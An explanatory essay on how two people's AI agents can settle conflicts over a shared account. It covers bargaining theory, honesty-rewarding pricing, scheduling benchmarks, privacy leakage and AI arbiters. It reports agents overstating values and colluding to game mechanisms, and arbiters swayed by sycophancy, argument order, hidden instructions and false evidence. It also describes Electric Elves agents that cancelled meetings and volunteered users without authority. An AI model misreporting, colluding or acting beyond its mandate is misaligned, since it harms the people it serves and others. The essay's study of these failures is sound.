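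Suppose Ana's agent offers $20 and Ben's asks for $140. Ana would gain $130 at her agent's price and $10 at Ben's, so she would lose 92% of her gain by accepting his. Ben would lose 94% of his by accepting hers. Ana would lose the smaller share, so her agent concedes, perhaps raising its offer to $30. Ben would now lose only 86% by accepting, which is less than Ana's share, so his agent concedes next. If each concession is just large enough to pass the turn to the other side, the agents settle at about $81.

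Delay can change how the gain is split. In another standard model, the sides take turns making offers and the gain shrinks with each round. If it shrinks by 10% a round, the side that makes the first offer gets about 53%, or $73 of the $138. A side does better when the other loses more from waiting. This favours Ben's agent, which loses nothing by waiting, while Ana's has a due date to meet.

### Who benefits from the default

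It may seem odd that Ana should pay Ben $81 to leave her car insurance alone. She does so only because the cancellation stands if they fail to agree. A different default gives a different price:

| If the agents do not agree | What Ana's budget pays Ben's |
|---|---|
| The cancellation stands | $81 |
| Each outcome is equally likely | $40.50 |
| The payment goes ahead | $0 |

In the last case, Ben's agent would have to persuade Ana's to use instalments. But instalments would cost her $15 and save him only $12, so compensating her would cost him more than he saved. Authority therefore still matters when agents can negotiate, because a person with the right to stop a payment can charge for not using it.

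This also gives each side a reason to make the default worse for the other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to situations involving threats. If Ben's agent found that cancelling bills led to compensation, it could raise the minimum balance so that more of Ana's bills would take the account below it. A person can also gain from the threat of no agreement by instructing their agent to be stubborn.

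Ana and Ben could avoid this by agreeing in advance to split any fee caused by a deadlock equally between their budgets. The disagreement point would then be a loss of $75 each. Compared with that loss, paying at once is worth $75 to Ana and $63 to Ben, while paying in instalments is worth $60 to Ana and $75 to Ben. Multiplying the two gains gives 4,725 for paying at once and 4,500 for instalments, so the agents would pay at once, with no transfer between the budgets. Ben's agent would also have its own reason to meet the deadline, because Ben would bear half the fee.

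### How much agents give away

Nash's solution assumes that both sides are equally good at bargaining. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tests how well an agent represents its user against another person's agent.

In the calendar tasks, the other agent asks for a meeting at a time when the user is busy. At least three slots are free for both people, but the slots one person likes most are the ones the other likes least. In the shopping tasks, a buyer's agent haggles over one product with a seller's agent, whose opening price is above the most the buyer would pay. Each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

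The main score is the share of the available gain that the agent gets for its user. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a price of $90 scores 0.25 for the buyer's agent, because the buyer keeps $10 of the possible $40.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against an opponent based on Gemini 3 Flash. The agents nearly always booked the meeting or closed the sale, but in the shopping tasks they scored close to zero, giving almost all the gain to the seller. They did better in the calendar tasks, though their average score was still below the midpoint. Telling GPT-5.4 to check all its information and push for the best result raised its score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the shopping tasks, but the same advice hardly helped GPT-4.1.

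A second score measures whether the agent negotiated carefully, for example by checking the calendar and making a counter-offer before giving way. In 95% of shopping tasks, GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores. In roughly 90% of tasks, the other three models negotiated carefully but still got a poor deal. Telling agents to try harder would therefore not fix the whole problem.

Manipulative opponents did further damage. In the calendar tasks, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with them and got substantially worse results.

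These results matter less to a couple than to a shopper. By design, one side's loss was the other's gain, so a weak agent only transferred value to the other side. If Ana's agent paid Ben's agent $120 instead of $81, the household would be no poorer, but one partner would be harmed if their agent gave way every month. The tests also treated each negotiation as a single encounter between strangers, and Microsoft acknowledges that compromise is sometimes right when the relationship matters. The opponent always made the first offer, which may have skewed the results in its favour.

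### A price that rewards honesty

Both Nash bargaining and the weighted totals described earlier depend on honest reports. The *Clarke mechanism* is a pricing rule that makes honesty each agent's best choice, whatever the other agents report. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports how much each option is worth to its principal.
2. The system chooses the option with the highest total.
3. It charges each agent's principal for the loss her agent's report causes the others, which is what they could have had without that report minus what they get with it.

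In a simple choice between paying the $640 and cancelling, Ana's agent reports that paying is worth $150 to her, and Ben's reports that cancelling is worth $12 to him. The payment goes ahead. Without Ana's report, Ben would have been $12 better off, so the system charges her $12. It charges Ben nothing because his report did not change the outcome.

If Ben's agent reports $200 instead, it wins and the payment stays cancelled. The system then charges Ben $150, the value of what Ana lost, which is far more than the $12 he saves.

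Ana's agent cannot gain by lying either. If it reports $100, the payment still goes ahead and she still owes $12, because her charge depends only on Ben's report. If it reports $10, she avoids the charge but loses the payment, which costs her $150.

Small exaggerations also fail. Suppose instalments are a third option and Ben's agent claims that keeping the balance above $1,500 is worth $20 rather than $12. The total is $150 for paying at once and $155 for instalments ($135 plus $20), so instalments are chosen. Ana would have had $150 without Ben's report and now has $135, so Ben owes $15 for a change that saves him $12.

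Even when everyone reports honestly, some people may be unhappy with the result. If the payment goes ahead, the $12 bank fee comes out of Ben's budget and he gets nothing in return. He would have been better off cancelling the payment, so he has no reason to use the mechanism if he can still cancel on his own. The mechanism works only if the couple adopt it before they know who will win, and the bank or some other system enforces it.

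### Where the charge goes

Giving Ana's $12 to Ben would cover his $12 fee, but it would also reward him if his agent overstated the fee, because her charge equals whatever his agent reports. If his agent reported $149, the payment would still go ahead and he would collect $149.

Any rebate must therefore be independent of the recipient's own bid, as *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) explains. With only two people, this rules out rebates. Ben's rebate could depend only on Ana's bid. Suppose it were $5 whenever she bids $150. If Ben's agent then bid $0, the system would charge Ana nothing and would have no money to pay him. The same argument applies to a rebate for Ana.

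Larger groups can sometimes get part of the money back. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) cites a theorem by Green and Laffont showing that no mechanism of this kind can always reward honesty, choose the best option and return all the money. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the charges can be large enough to leave the group noticeably worse off.

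A firm can accept this because the charges can go from the department to the company's general budget. A couple would have to send the money outside the household, for example to a charity. If it went into a joint holiday fund, Ben would benefit from every dollar Ana paid, so his agent would again have a reason to exaggerate.

### Prices favour people with more money

The Clarke mechanism measures how much someone wants something by how much they would pay, which works poorly if one person has much more money than the other. Suppose Ana has $200 a month to spend on herself and Ben has $2,000. Ana sleeps badly in a warm room and would pay $5 a night to keep it cool. Ben slightly prefers it warm and would pay $8. Ben's agent wins every night, even though Ana cares more, and Ben can easily afford the $5 charge.

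*A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* makes the same objection to using the mechanism for votes on matters other than money. It proposes grouping a large population by wealth and weighting each group's votes so that all groups have equal influence on average. A household is too small for this, and Ana and Ben would have to negotiate the weights.

A household or organisation could instead give each agent 100 points a month to bid with in place of money. This would separate influence from income, but points that are worthless outside the system weaken the reward for honesty. An agent with 60 points left on the last day of the month has no reason to save them, so it may bid all 60 on something trivial.

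Departments have the same problem when their budgets differ. A large sales department could outbid a small safety team for an engineer's time, even if the firm needs the safety work more. A finance director can correct this by giving the safety team more money or by keeping some of the engineer's time out of the market.

### When markets between agents work

A large firm might have dozens of agents competing for staff time, computing power and meeting rooms, with prices for all of them. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, worked out when such prices can coordinate agents without a central planner. They studied markets for computing services whose capacity belongs to several operators. Their guarantee of an efficient market with honest reports requires the following:

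- Any two limits on capacity either cover entirely separate things, or one covers everything that the other does.
- Each task needs at most one item from the market, though that item can be a ready-made package.
- An agent's tasks are independent of each other. They do not share a spending limit, and none of them is worth more because another succeeds.
- The quality and speed of each item stay fixed during a round of trading.
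- A dollar is worth the same to an agent however much it has already spent.
- The system finds the best possible allocation, not an approximate one, and sets charges by the Clarke rule.

Companies can easily break the condition about limits. Suppose Sales and Support can each afford one purchase, and the firm will pay for only one trip between them. The travel limit overlaps both departments' limits without containing either. A trip is worth $1,000 to Sales and $900 to Support. Sales could instead buy software worth $800 to it, and Support could buy equipment worth $100 to it. If the system accepts the highest bid first, Sales gets the trip and Support gets the equipment, for a total value of $1,100. The best allocation gives Sales the software and Support the trip, worth $1,700 in total.

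In simulations by Lovén and colleagues, overlapping limits caused smaller losses than in this example. With one overlap and high demand, serving the highest bids first missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds, but the worst of 2,000 rounds still achieved 95% of the possible value. Adding a joint budget to a system without overlaps led to misses in 14.4% of rounds. Splitting that budget eliminated these misses but reduced the demand the system could serve.

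When the limits overlapped and the allocation was sometimes wrong, at least one agent could profit from a false report in all ten runs at the main test setting. An ordinary market, which adjusts prices to balance supply and demand, could be manipulated even without overlaps, especially when resources were scarce. An agent could profit by lying in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% at a tenth of that capacity. The most common lie was to overstate values by 10% to 30%.

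Fixed prices did about as well as the adjusting market when demand was high, and slightly worse when it was moderate. A firm might still prefer them because they do not depend on what agents say their tasks are worth. The firm could charge departments a set amount for each day they reserve money from a shared budget.

Even with the right limits and charges, agents can cheat as a group. Suppose three departments are deciding whether to buy a database. It is worth $1,500 to Sales, but Support and Legal would each save $500 by not buying it. If everyone is honest, the firm buys it. But if Support and Legal each claim they would save $2,000, the firm doesn't buy it, and neither department pays anything. Either claim alone would have stopped the purchase, so neither department is charged for changing the outcome. Lovén and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such coalitions.

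Households do not meet several of these conditions. A monthly spending limit makes an agent's tasks depend on each other, and a cat sitter is worth little if the flight falls through. With only two agents, competition also cannot set a price.

### Five agents arranging meetings

Calendar scheduling is a more common test of negotiation than insurance, and it often involves no payments. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had five agents arrange meetings for five people. Each agent could see only its own person's calendar, which had 16 slots. In each of 90 tasks, the agents had to schedule five meetings one after another, each for three of the five people.

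Most of the slots were already full. Some commitments were fixed, and agents could move others for a penalty. In half of the tasks, the penalty was 1 for every move. In the other half, the penalty for moving an errand was 1, 2 or 3, shown to the agents as 1, 10 and 100 to make the differences clear. The agents exchanged messages, and then each separately recorded the meeting in a slot. A meeting counted as scheduled only if everyone put it in the same slot and every earlier meeting was still in the same slot for all its participants.

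The last three columns below are for the tasks with unequal costs:

| Model | Meetings scheduled, equal costs | Meetings scheduled, unequal costs | Extra cost | Uneven burden | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
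| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |

*Extra cost* is how much more an agent's person gave up in a game than they would have under the lowest-cost schedule. *Uneven burden* is how far that extra cost was from the average for the five people in the game. Lower is better in the last three columns.

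When costs were equal, the extra cost was small for every model, between 0.18 and 0.44. The models differed more clearly when costs were unequal. Meetings that agents failed to schedule add nothing to the extra cost, which makes models that scheduled fewer, such as Llama 4 Maverick, look better. Even among agents that scheduled all their meetings, 26% had some avoidable cost. Sending more messages did not reliably reduce it.

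### Agents that hide their costs

GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its users' calendars and had the most uneven burden. Zou and colleagues looked at its messages to find out why. It proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its user's availability at least as often. But it mentioned inconvenience or constraints on its own side in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the others. The other agents could therefore tell which slots were possible, but had little information about which ones would be hard on its user.

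The instructions barred all the agents from sharing cost figures, but the agents could still describe a slot as difficult to free. If an agent never does so, however discreet that may seem, its person may end up moving a job interview so that someone else can keep a haircut appointment.

Privacy and fairness do not always conflict. Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest privacy loss and the most even burden. The evidence about hidden inconvenience comes mainly from one model, and the text patterns used to identify the relevant messages missed about a third of them in a check. Still, the difference between 6.3% and 29.2% is large, and the explanation is plausible. An agent can keep the reason for an appointment private and still say that moving it would be hard.

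### Simple protocols did better

Zou and colleagues also ran fixed protocols, in which ordinary programs exchange standard messages:

- **IMAP.** One participant's program asks the others what each slot would cost them. It adds up the answers and picks the cheapest slot for the group.
- **SD-MAP.** The program proposes one slot at a time, and the others answer only that it is possible or impossible.
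- **DSM.** The program proposes several slots, and the others score them from 0 to 11. A low score above zero costs points, which discourages people from calling every slot inconvenient. The open version proposes up to 12 slots at a time and the private version up to two.

| Protocol | Meetings scheduled, equal costs | Meetings scheduled, unequal costs | Extra cost, unequal costs | Privacy loss, unequal costs |
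|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 100% | 100% | 0.32 | 12.4 |
| DSM, open | 100% | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.6 |
| SD-MAP | 62.2% | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.1 |
| DSM, private | 45.8% | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.0 |

IMAP scheduled every meeting, using two messages for each, and its extra cost was lower than that of every language model except Llama 4 Maverick, which failed to schedule 23% of its meetings. The protocols that revealed almost nothing often failed. The protocols' privacy scores use a different measure from the language models' scores, so the two tables are not directly comparable on privacy.

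For routine scheduling, Ana's and Ben's agents might therefore do best to communicate with their principals in ordinary language and with each other through a fixed protocol. But IMAP accepts whatever costs the agents report, so an agent that reported 100 for every slot before 10 a.m. would never have an early meeting. CalBench assumed that agents report truthfully and did not test what happens when they don't.

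### Privacy as a cost of negotiating

Information that helps two sides reach a deal can also make the deal more expensive for the person who reveals it. Suppose Ben's agent believes that the insurer's late fee is only $30. Under the Nash solution, Ana would then pay Ben $21, half the sum of $30 and $12. If her agent reveals that the fee is $150, the price rises to $81, so keeping the fee private would save her $60. But if her agent made the fee seem lower than $12, Ben's agent would conclude that no deal was possible, and Ana would owe the insurer $150.

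CalBench measures privacy loss by asking each agent after every round how its beliefs about the others' calendars have changed. It counts only changes towards the truth, and subtracts an allowance for what agents have to reveal to schedule anything. A score of 8 means the others learned roughly eight slots' worth of information beyond that allowance. These scores are probably underestimates, because a separate model that read the messages from one set of 90 games found about 70% more such leakage than the agents had reported.

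The agent that spoke first in a negotiation revealed more about its user's schedule, 4.7 slots' worth per meeting compared with 3.8 for the others, and got no clear saving in return. If Ana's agent always opened the discussion, Ben's would gradually learn more about her week than hers learned about his, so the two agents could take turns going first.

Agents also pass on what they learn. Zou and colleagues ran an earlier set of CalBench games that included attempts to extract private information. They counted 1,757 messages in which an agent appeared to tell a third agent about someone else's costs or errands. Only 35 of nearly 37,000 messages revealed what a private event was, such as a medical appointment. They observed no leaks of that kind in the main tests.

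Wang and Jiang (2026) studied leaks of more personal information with the AgentSocialBench benchmark. In one scenario, two people's fitness agents plan joint workouts, and one agent must not reveal its user's heart condition. With no privacy instructions, the eight models tested had leakage rates of 14% to 29% when different users' agents worked together, and 40% to 67% when one user's agents shared information across areas of that user's life, such as health and social plans. Ana's medical details could therefore reach her own calendar agent and then Ben's agent.

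Wang and Jiang found that teaching agents how to put sensitive facts in vaguer terms could make them mention those facts more often. An agent that would have said nothing might say that its user has "some health considerations". Withholding information that the agent does not need for the negotiation would be safer.

### Agreeing without talking

Agents that share an aim may be able to avoid most negotiation. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with simulated robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the team's shared aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If two chose the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the program chose at random.

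In one example, the first robot is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while the second is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A rule that favours the first robot gives it G and sends the second to H, so the team finishes in 8 steps. If both robots choose the second for G, the first goes to H and the team finishes in 5.

Across 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time. Gemma 4 12B had the highest rate, at 99.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, at 60.6%. With every model, the teams finished sooner on average than under a rule that always favoured the robot with the lowest number, by between 0.28 and 2.76 steps.

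The conditions were unusually favourable. The robots in each team knew they were running copies of the same model, and they had the same map and list of costs. Most importantly, they all received the same payoff, so no robot lost anything by giving way.

The agents could use this method when Ana and Ben want the same thing, for example to choose which agent should order the cat food. It would not settle who pays for the insurance. Even if both agents had all the figures and independently named the same plan, the money would still have to come from one budget, and Ana or Ben might reasonably refuse. If further talks also fail, they need someone else to make a binding decision.

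## Arbitration by another agent or a person

An arbiter can be a program, an AI model or a person, as long as it is not one of the agents in conflict and its decision binds them both. Ana and Ben need one when their agents have failed to negotiate an agreement and no priority rule settles the conflict because the two people rank equally.

Agents may also need an arbiter because they disagree about the facts. Suppose Ana's agent says the insurer charges $150 the day after the due date, and Ben's says there is a ten-day grace period. Further bargaining will not reveal who is right, but an arbiter can ask the insurer. Agents may also need an arbiter when a deadline is close, because talks that might succeed by Friday are no use for a payment due on Wednesday.

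### The insurance payment before an arbiter

Suppose the due date is two days away, the payment stands cancelled, and Ana and Ben have authorised an arbiter to settle disputes over the joint account. A case could go like this:

1. The arbiter freezes the bill, so the bank refuses further changes from either agent. The freeze has to end before the due date, or Ben would win without a ruling.
2. The arbiter collects both mandates, the bank's record of who ordered what, the insurer's letter and the bank's list of charges. The agents' own logs are less reliable.
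3. Each agent makes its case, sees the other's case and replies once.
4. The arbiter decides.
5. It gives its reasons in a few sentences, including which facts it accepted.
6. The bank carries out the decision. Both agents receive it as an instruction that overrides their earlier ones for this bill. Otherwise Ben's agent might see the lower balance and cancel something else.
7. Ana or Ben can appeal.

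The third and fifth steps come from the law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) discusses the principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides. Each side should be able to respond to the material used to make the decision, and should be given reasons for the outcome. This is fair to the parties and makes a correct decision more likely.

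One-sided arguments easily sway some AI models. Suttle and Lillis had models decide legal cases from the facts alone, then gave them the same facts with an argument for the side they had ruled against. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, changed its decision in 93% of trials, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. If an arbiter as easily swayed as Qwen3-32B heard only the agent that complained, it would usually side with that agent.

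The fourth step depends on what Ana and Ben have asked the arbiter to achieve. If it looks for the lowest combined cost, it will order the full payment, which costs $12, rather than the instalments, which cost $15. If it has to respect both instructions, it will order the instalments. If it can also move money between budgets, it could improve on both outcomes by ordering the full payment and charging Ana the $12 bank fee. She would then pay $12 instead of $15, and Ben would pay nothing.

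That ruling breaks the wording of Ben's instruction but serves its purpose. The couple should therefore decide in advance whether the arbiter may depart from an instruction, and tell it the reason for each one.

An appeal has to come before the $640 reaches the insurer to make much difference. After that, it can still change who bears the $12, but it may not get the $640 back.

A person or a different model should also hear the appeal, again from both sides. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher reasoning setting changed its decision in 11% of trials when it saw the facts and the opposing argument afresh, but in 55% when it also saw its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. With a model like this, a losing agent could often win just by objecting. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its mind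 less often when it saw its earlier decision.

### Programs, AI models and people as arbiters

| | Fixed-rule program | AI model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Almost instant | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days |
| **Cost of a case** | Close to nothing | Usually small | The person's time |
| **Consistency** | Same answer for the same facts | Can change with the order or wording of the arguments | People often disagree with each other |
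| **How an agent could manipulate it** | Fit the request to the rule, such as $639 to stay below a $640 limit | Persuasive wording, false evidence or hidden instructions | Persuasion, pressure or personal loyalty |

A fixed-rule program suits small, frequent disputes that depend on amounts and dates. An AI model can also read the insurer's letter and consider why Ben wanted a minimum balance. A person who knows the couple may understand things that aren't in either agent's records, but few people want to settle a dispute about a $12 fee late at night.

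Professional arbitration combines the last two. Since November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international centre, the AAA-ICDR (2025), have offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AAA-ICDR explained before the launch that the system evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can revise. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* reports that the association expects the system to save at least 20% to 25% of the time and about 35% of the cost, and that every award requires a human's judgment and signature. Paying a human reviewer makes sense for a building contract, but would cost more than the dispute between Ana and Ben is worth.

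A small study of a single system that serves several users suggests that people may welcome an AI arbiter at home. In *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025), 12 people used the system to plan a week for invented housemates, colleagues or care-home residents with conflicting wishes. Ten thought AI was suited to finding and resolving such conflicts, partly because people find it draining. But seven ran into failures, such as overlooked preferences or inconsistent decisions. One complained that the system sometimes favoured her preferences over her roommate's and sometimes did the opposite. Participants wanted to see which rules the system had considered and to check the result.

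### How AI models judge disputes

AI models do not always apply even a fixed ranking correctly, as the Muses-Bench results showed. Disputes with good arguments on both sides are even harder. For their main experiment, Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty set-ups of AI judges then received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, and had to name a winner.

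The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge who ignored their skill would have let each win half the time. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of cases. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won from 63% to more than 90%. An advocate's skill should have some influence, since an arbiter should listen to good arguments. But if Ana pays for a better agent than Ben's, she could win disputes she would otherwise lose.

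Giving both agents the same information would probably reduce this advantage only a little. Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but mostly by small margins. An arbiter could also replace free text with a form that has fields for the amount, the deadline and the supporting documents, so that eloquence matters less.

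The order of the arguments also affects the ruling. When the researchers repeated the cases between the strongest and weakest advocates with the order of the two sides reversed, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and in 58% with GPT-5 nano at its lowest reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were between 14% and 18%. Only eight of the twenty set-ups significantly favoured the first or second position. The others also changed their verdicts, but sometimes in favour of the side presented first and sometimes the second, so choosing the order at random would not make a single ruling reliable.

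Later studies have found the same weakness in other tasks. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), better judges were less sensitive to order, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on choosing the better of two summaries. Reversing the order changed the choice in 24% to 53% of cases.

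Speaking order can also affect people's judgements. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges of debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

An AI arbiter can judge each case twice, changing which side's argument comes first, which is impractical with a person who remembers the first hearing. If it picks the same winner both times, the ruling stands. If not, it can pass the case to a person or apply a default that Ana and Ben chose in advance. The arbiter can also assess every argument separately before it names a winner. This method worked best in *DRAssist* (2025), which tested three AI models on disputes over car insurance and internet domain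 names.

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. By the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict in about 90% of cases if their errors are independent, but in only 82% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

False evidence can also mislead an arbiter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges. The arbiter should therefore get the insurer's terms from the insurer, even if Ben's agent has supplied a convincing copy.

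These results probably overstate the problem for simple household disputes. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases on which experts disagree, whereas a simple dispute may only require comparing a $150 late fee with a $12 bank fee. The figures are a better guide to disputes that can't be settled by comparing charges, such as whose medical appointment should move.

### Who appoints the arbiter

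Ana and Ben will find it easiest to agree on an arbiter when they open the account, before either knows who will need the arbiter. The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator also requires both sides to opt in, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. In a firm, the finance director can appoint one arbiter for every department.

If the company behind Ana's agent also supplied the arbiter, Ben would have good reason to object. The company would want to keep Ana as a customer, and the arbiter might be biased towards her agent's submissions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises research in which AI judges favoured answers from their own family of models, and favoured eloquent answers over more accurate ones.

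The bank could arbitrate instead, since it has the records and can carry out the ruling. But it earns $12 when the balance drops below $1,500, so it gains if its arbiter orders the full payment. Full payment may well be the best ruling, but Ben could not tell whether the bank had chosen it for that reason or to earn the $12.

Researchers who use AI models as judges have developed some safeguards. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measured whether models treat countries differently in political conflicts, used a judge from a company whose models were not under test. The researchers also had a second judge from another model family rescore the answers, and tried hiding the countries' names. Both judges led to the same main conclusions, and hiding the names made little difference. An arbiter for Ana and Ben could come from a third company and see them only as "party A" and "party B", though their agents'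 writing styles might still reveal who they are.

### Agents in conflict over a power grid

A third party can also help without imposing a decision. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), a study at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, compared three procedures for getting two agents to agree on the use of diesel generators and batteries in a simulated power network. Both agents were based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One represented a program that minimises costs, and the other a program that keeps reserves for emergencies.

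The researchers chose an hour when the agents wanted opposite things. The cost agent wanted to run the generators at full power and discharge the batteries. The reserve agent wanted to save the diesel and charge the batteries. They had up to ten rounds to agree, in one of three ways:

- In **direct negotiation**, the agents exchanged offers with each other.
- With a **mediator**, a third AI agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises.
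- In the **fixed procedure**, an ordinary program calculated a compromise after each round. If the agents had not agreed after ten rounds, its last compromise became the decision.

The program's compromise was a weighted average of the two proposals:

compromise = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is an agent's latest proposal. The agent's weight wᵢ is the distance of its opening proposal from the previous compromise, divided by the distance of its latest proposal from that compromise. An agent that moves closer to the compromise therefore gets more weight.

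Suppose Ana's agent opens at 21 degrees and Ben's at 17, so the first compromise is 19. If Ana's agent then moves to 20 and Ben's stays at 17, a plain average would fall to 18.5, leaving Ana worse off for conceding. The formula gives her agent a weight of 2 and Ben's a weight of 1, so the compromise stays at 19. With two agents and a single number, the compromise stays at the midpoint of the opening offers however much either agent concedes, as long as neither goes past it. The formula is more useful when the agents are negotiating over several things, because each can give way on whatever matters least to it.

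The agents in the study did make such a trade. They mostly settled on very little diesel and a modest use of the batteries, so each gave up something. The table gives their average scores over 20 trials, where 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 is the worst:

| Procedure | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
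| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation consistently led to efficient results, in which neither agent could have done better without the other doing worse. But the results varied widely from trial to trial and often favoured one side. Poudel and colleagues found that adding structure made the results more consistent and fairer, but less efficient.

The gap between the agents' average scores was 0.07 with both direct negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 with the mediator, so the averages do not show the gain in fairness. Poudel and colleagues judged fairness by how close individual trials came to an equal result, and uneven results in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Direct negotiation might therefore be better for both sides than the fixed procedure when a dispute recurs every week, though a more predictable procedure may be worth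 a slightly lower average in a single important dispute.

The paper follows one trial of each procedure in detail. In these trials, the agents agreed after five rounds of direct negotiation and after nine rounds with the mediator, but did not agree under the fixed procedure. There, the reserve agent refused to let the batteries discharge and cut its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02, so the program's last compromise applied.

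This small study simulated only one hour and used the same model for both sides. The published instructions also included a warning to the cost agent that it would not be considered in future if the two sides did not agree within ten rounds. Ana's and Ben's agents would have no such reason to settle.

### When to ask a person

An AI arbiter, or an agent acting alone, should ask a person when the expected loss from a wrong decision is greater than the cost of asking:

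ask if p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance of a wrong decision, *L* is what the mistake would cost, and *c* is the cost of interrupting someone and waiting for the answer. If there is a 20% chance of a $150 mistake and asking costs $5, the expected loss is $30, so the agent should ask. If the mistake would cost only $10, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should decide by itself. When asking costs $5 and the mistake would cost $150, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 3.3%.

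The rule assumes that the person will answer correctly and in time. If there is a 10% chance of an answer before the deadline, asking saves an expected $3, less than the $5 it costs. The agent also has to estimate *p*, and an overconfident agent will ask too rarely. If an agent asks about everything, people start approving its requests without reading them.

An agent deciding whether to ask someone must count other people's losses as well as its own user's. If Ben's agent counts only his, cancelling the insurance payment looks harmless, so the agent has no reason to ask anyone. Waiting for Ben's answer can also cost Ana $150 and Ben nothing.

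### The Electric Elves

Researchers encountered this problem in 2000, when members of a group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave themselves personal agents in a project called Electric Elves. Each agent represented one person at the office. The agents, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered their users for presentations (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, *Electric Elves*, 2008).

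Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what went wrong. The first version learned from examples when to decide and when to ask its user. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting for news that never came. The researchers then added a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, the agent acted by itself. When they put this version into constant use, its failures included the following:

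- Milind Tambe's agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
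- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It had again generalised from a few examples, and acted when the time limit ran out.

The limit had stopped the agents from waiting endlessly, but it made them take decisions they were not competent to make. Scerri and colleagues therefore developed *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of asking, buying time and acting. For instance, an agent might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, ask again and then decide.

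To compare strategies, the agent estimates how good each person's or agent's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much waiting would harm the whole group, and how much harm would come from arranging more time. For a user who was in the office before a small meeting, deciding without asking had an expected value of 14.8 points. Asking first and then deciding had an expected value of 41.9, while asking and then waiting indefinitely had one of −277 because of the harm to the other participants.

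The new version also prevented agents from rescheduling a meeting more than three times, which ruled out another series of 50 delays. Users could add their own restrictions, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime.

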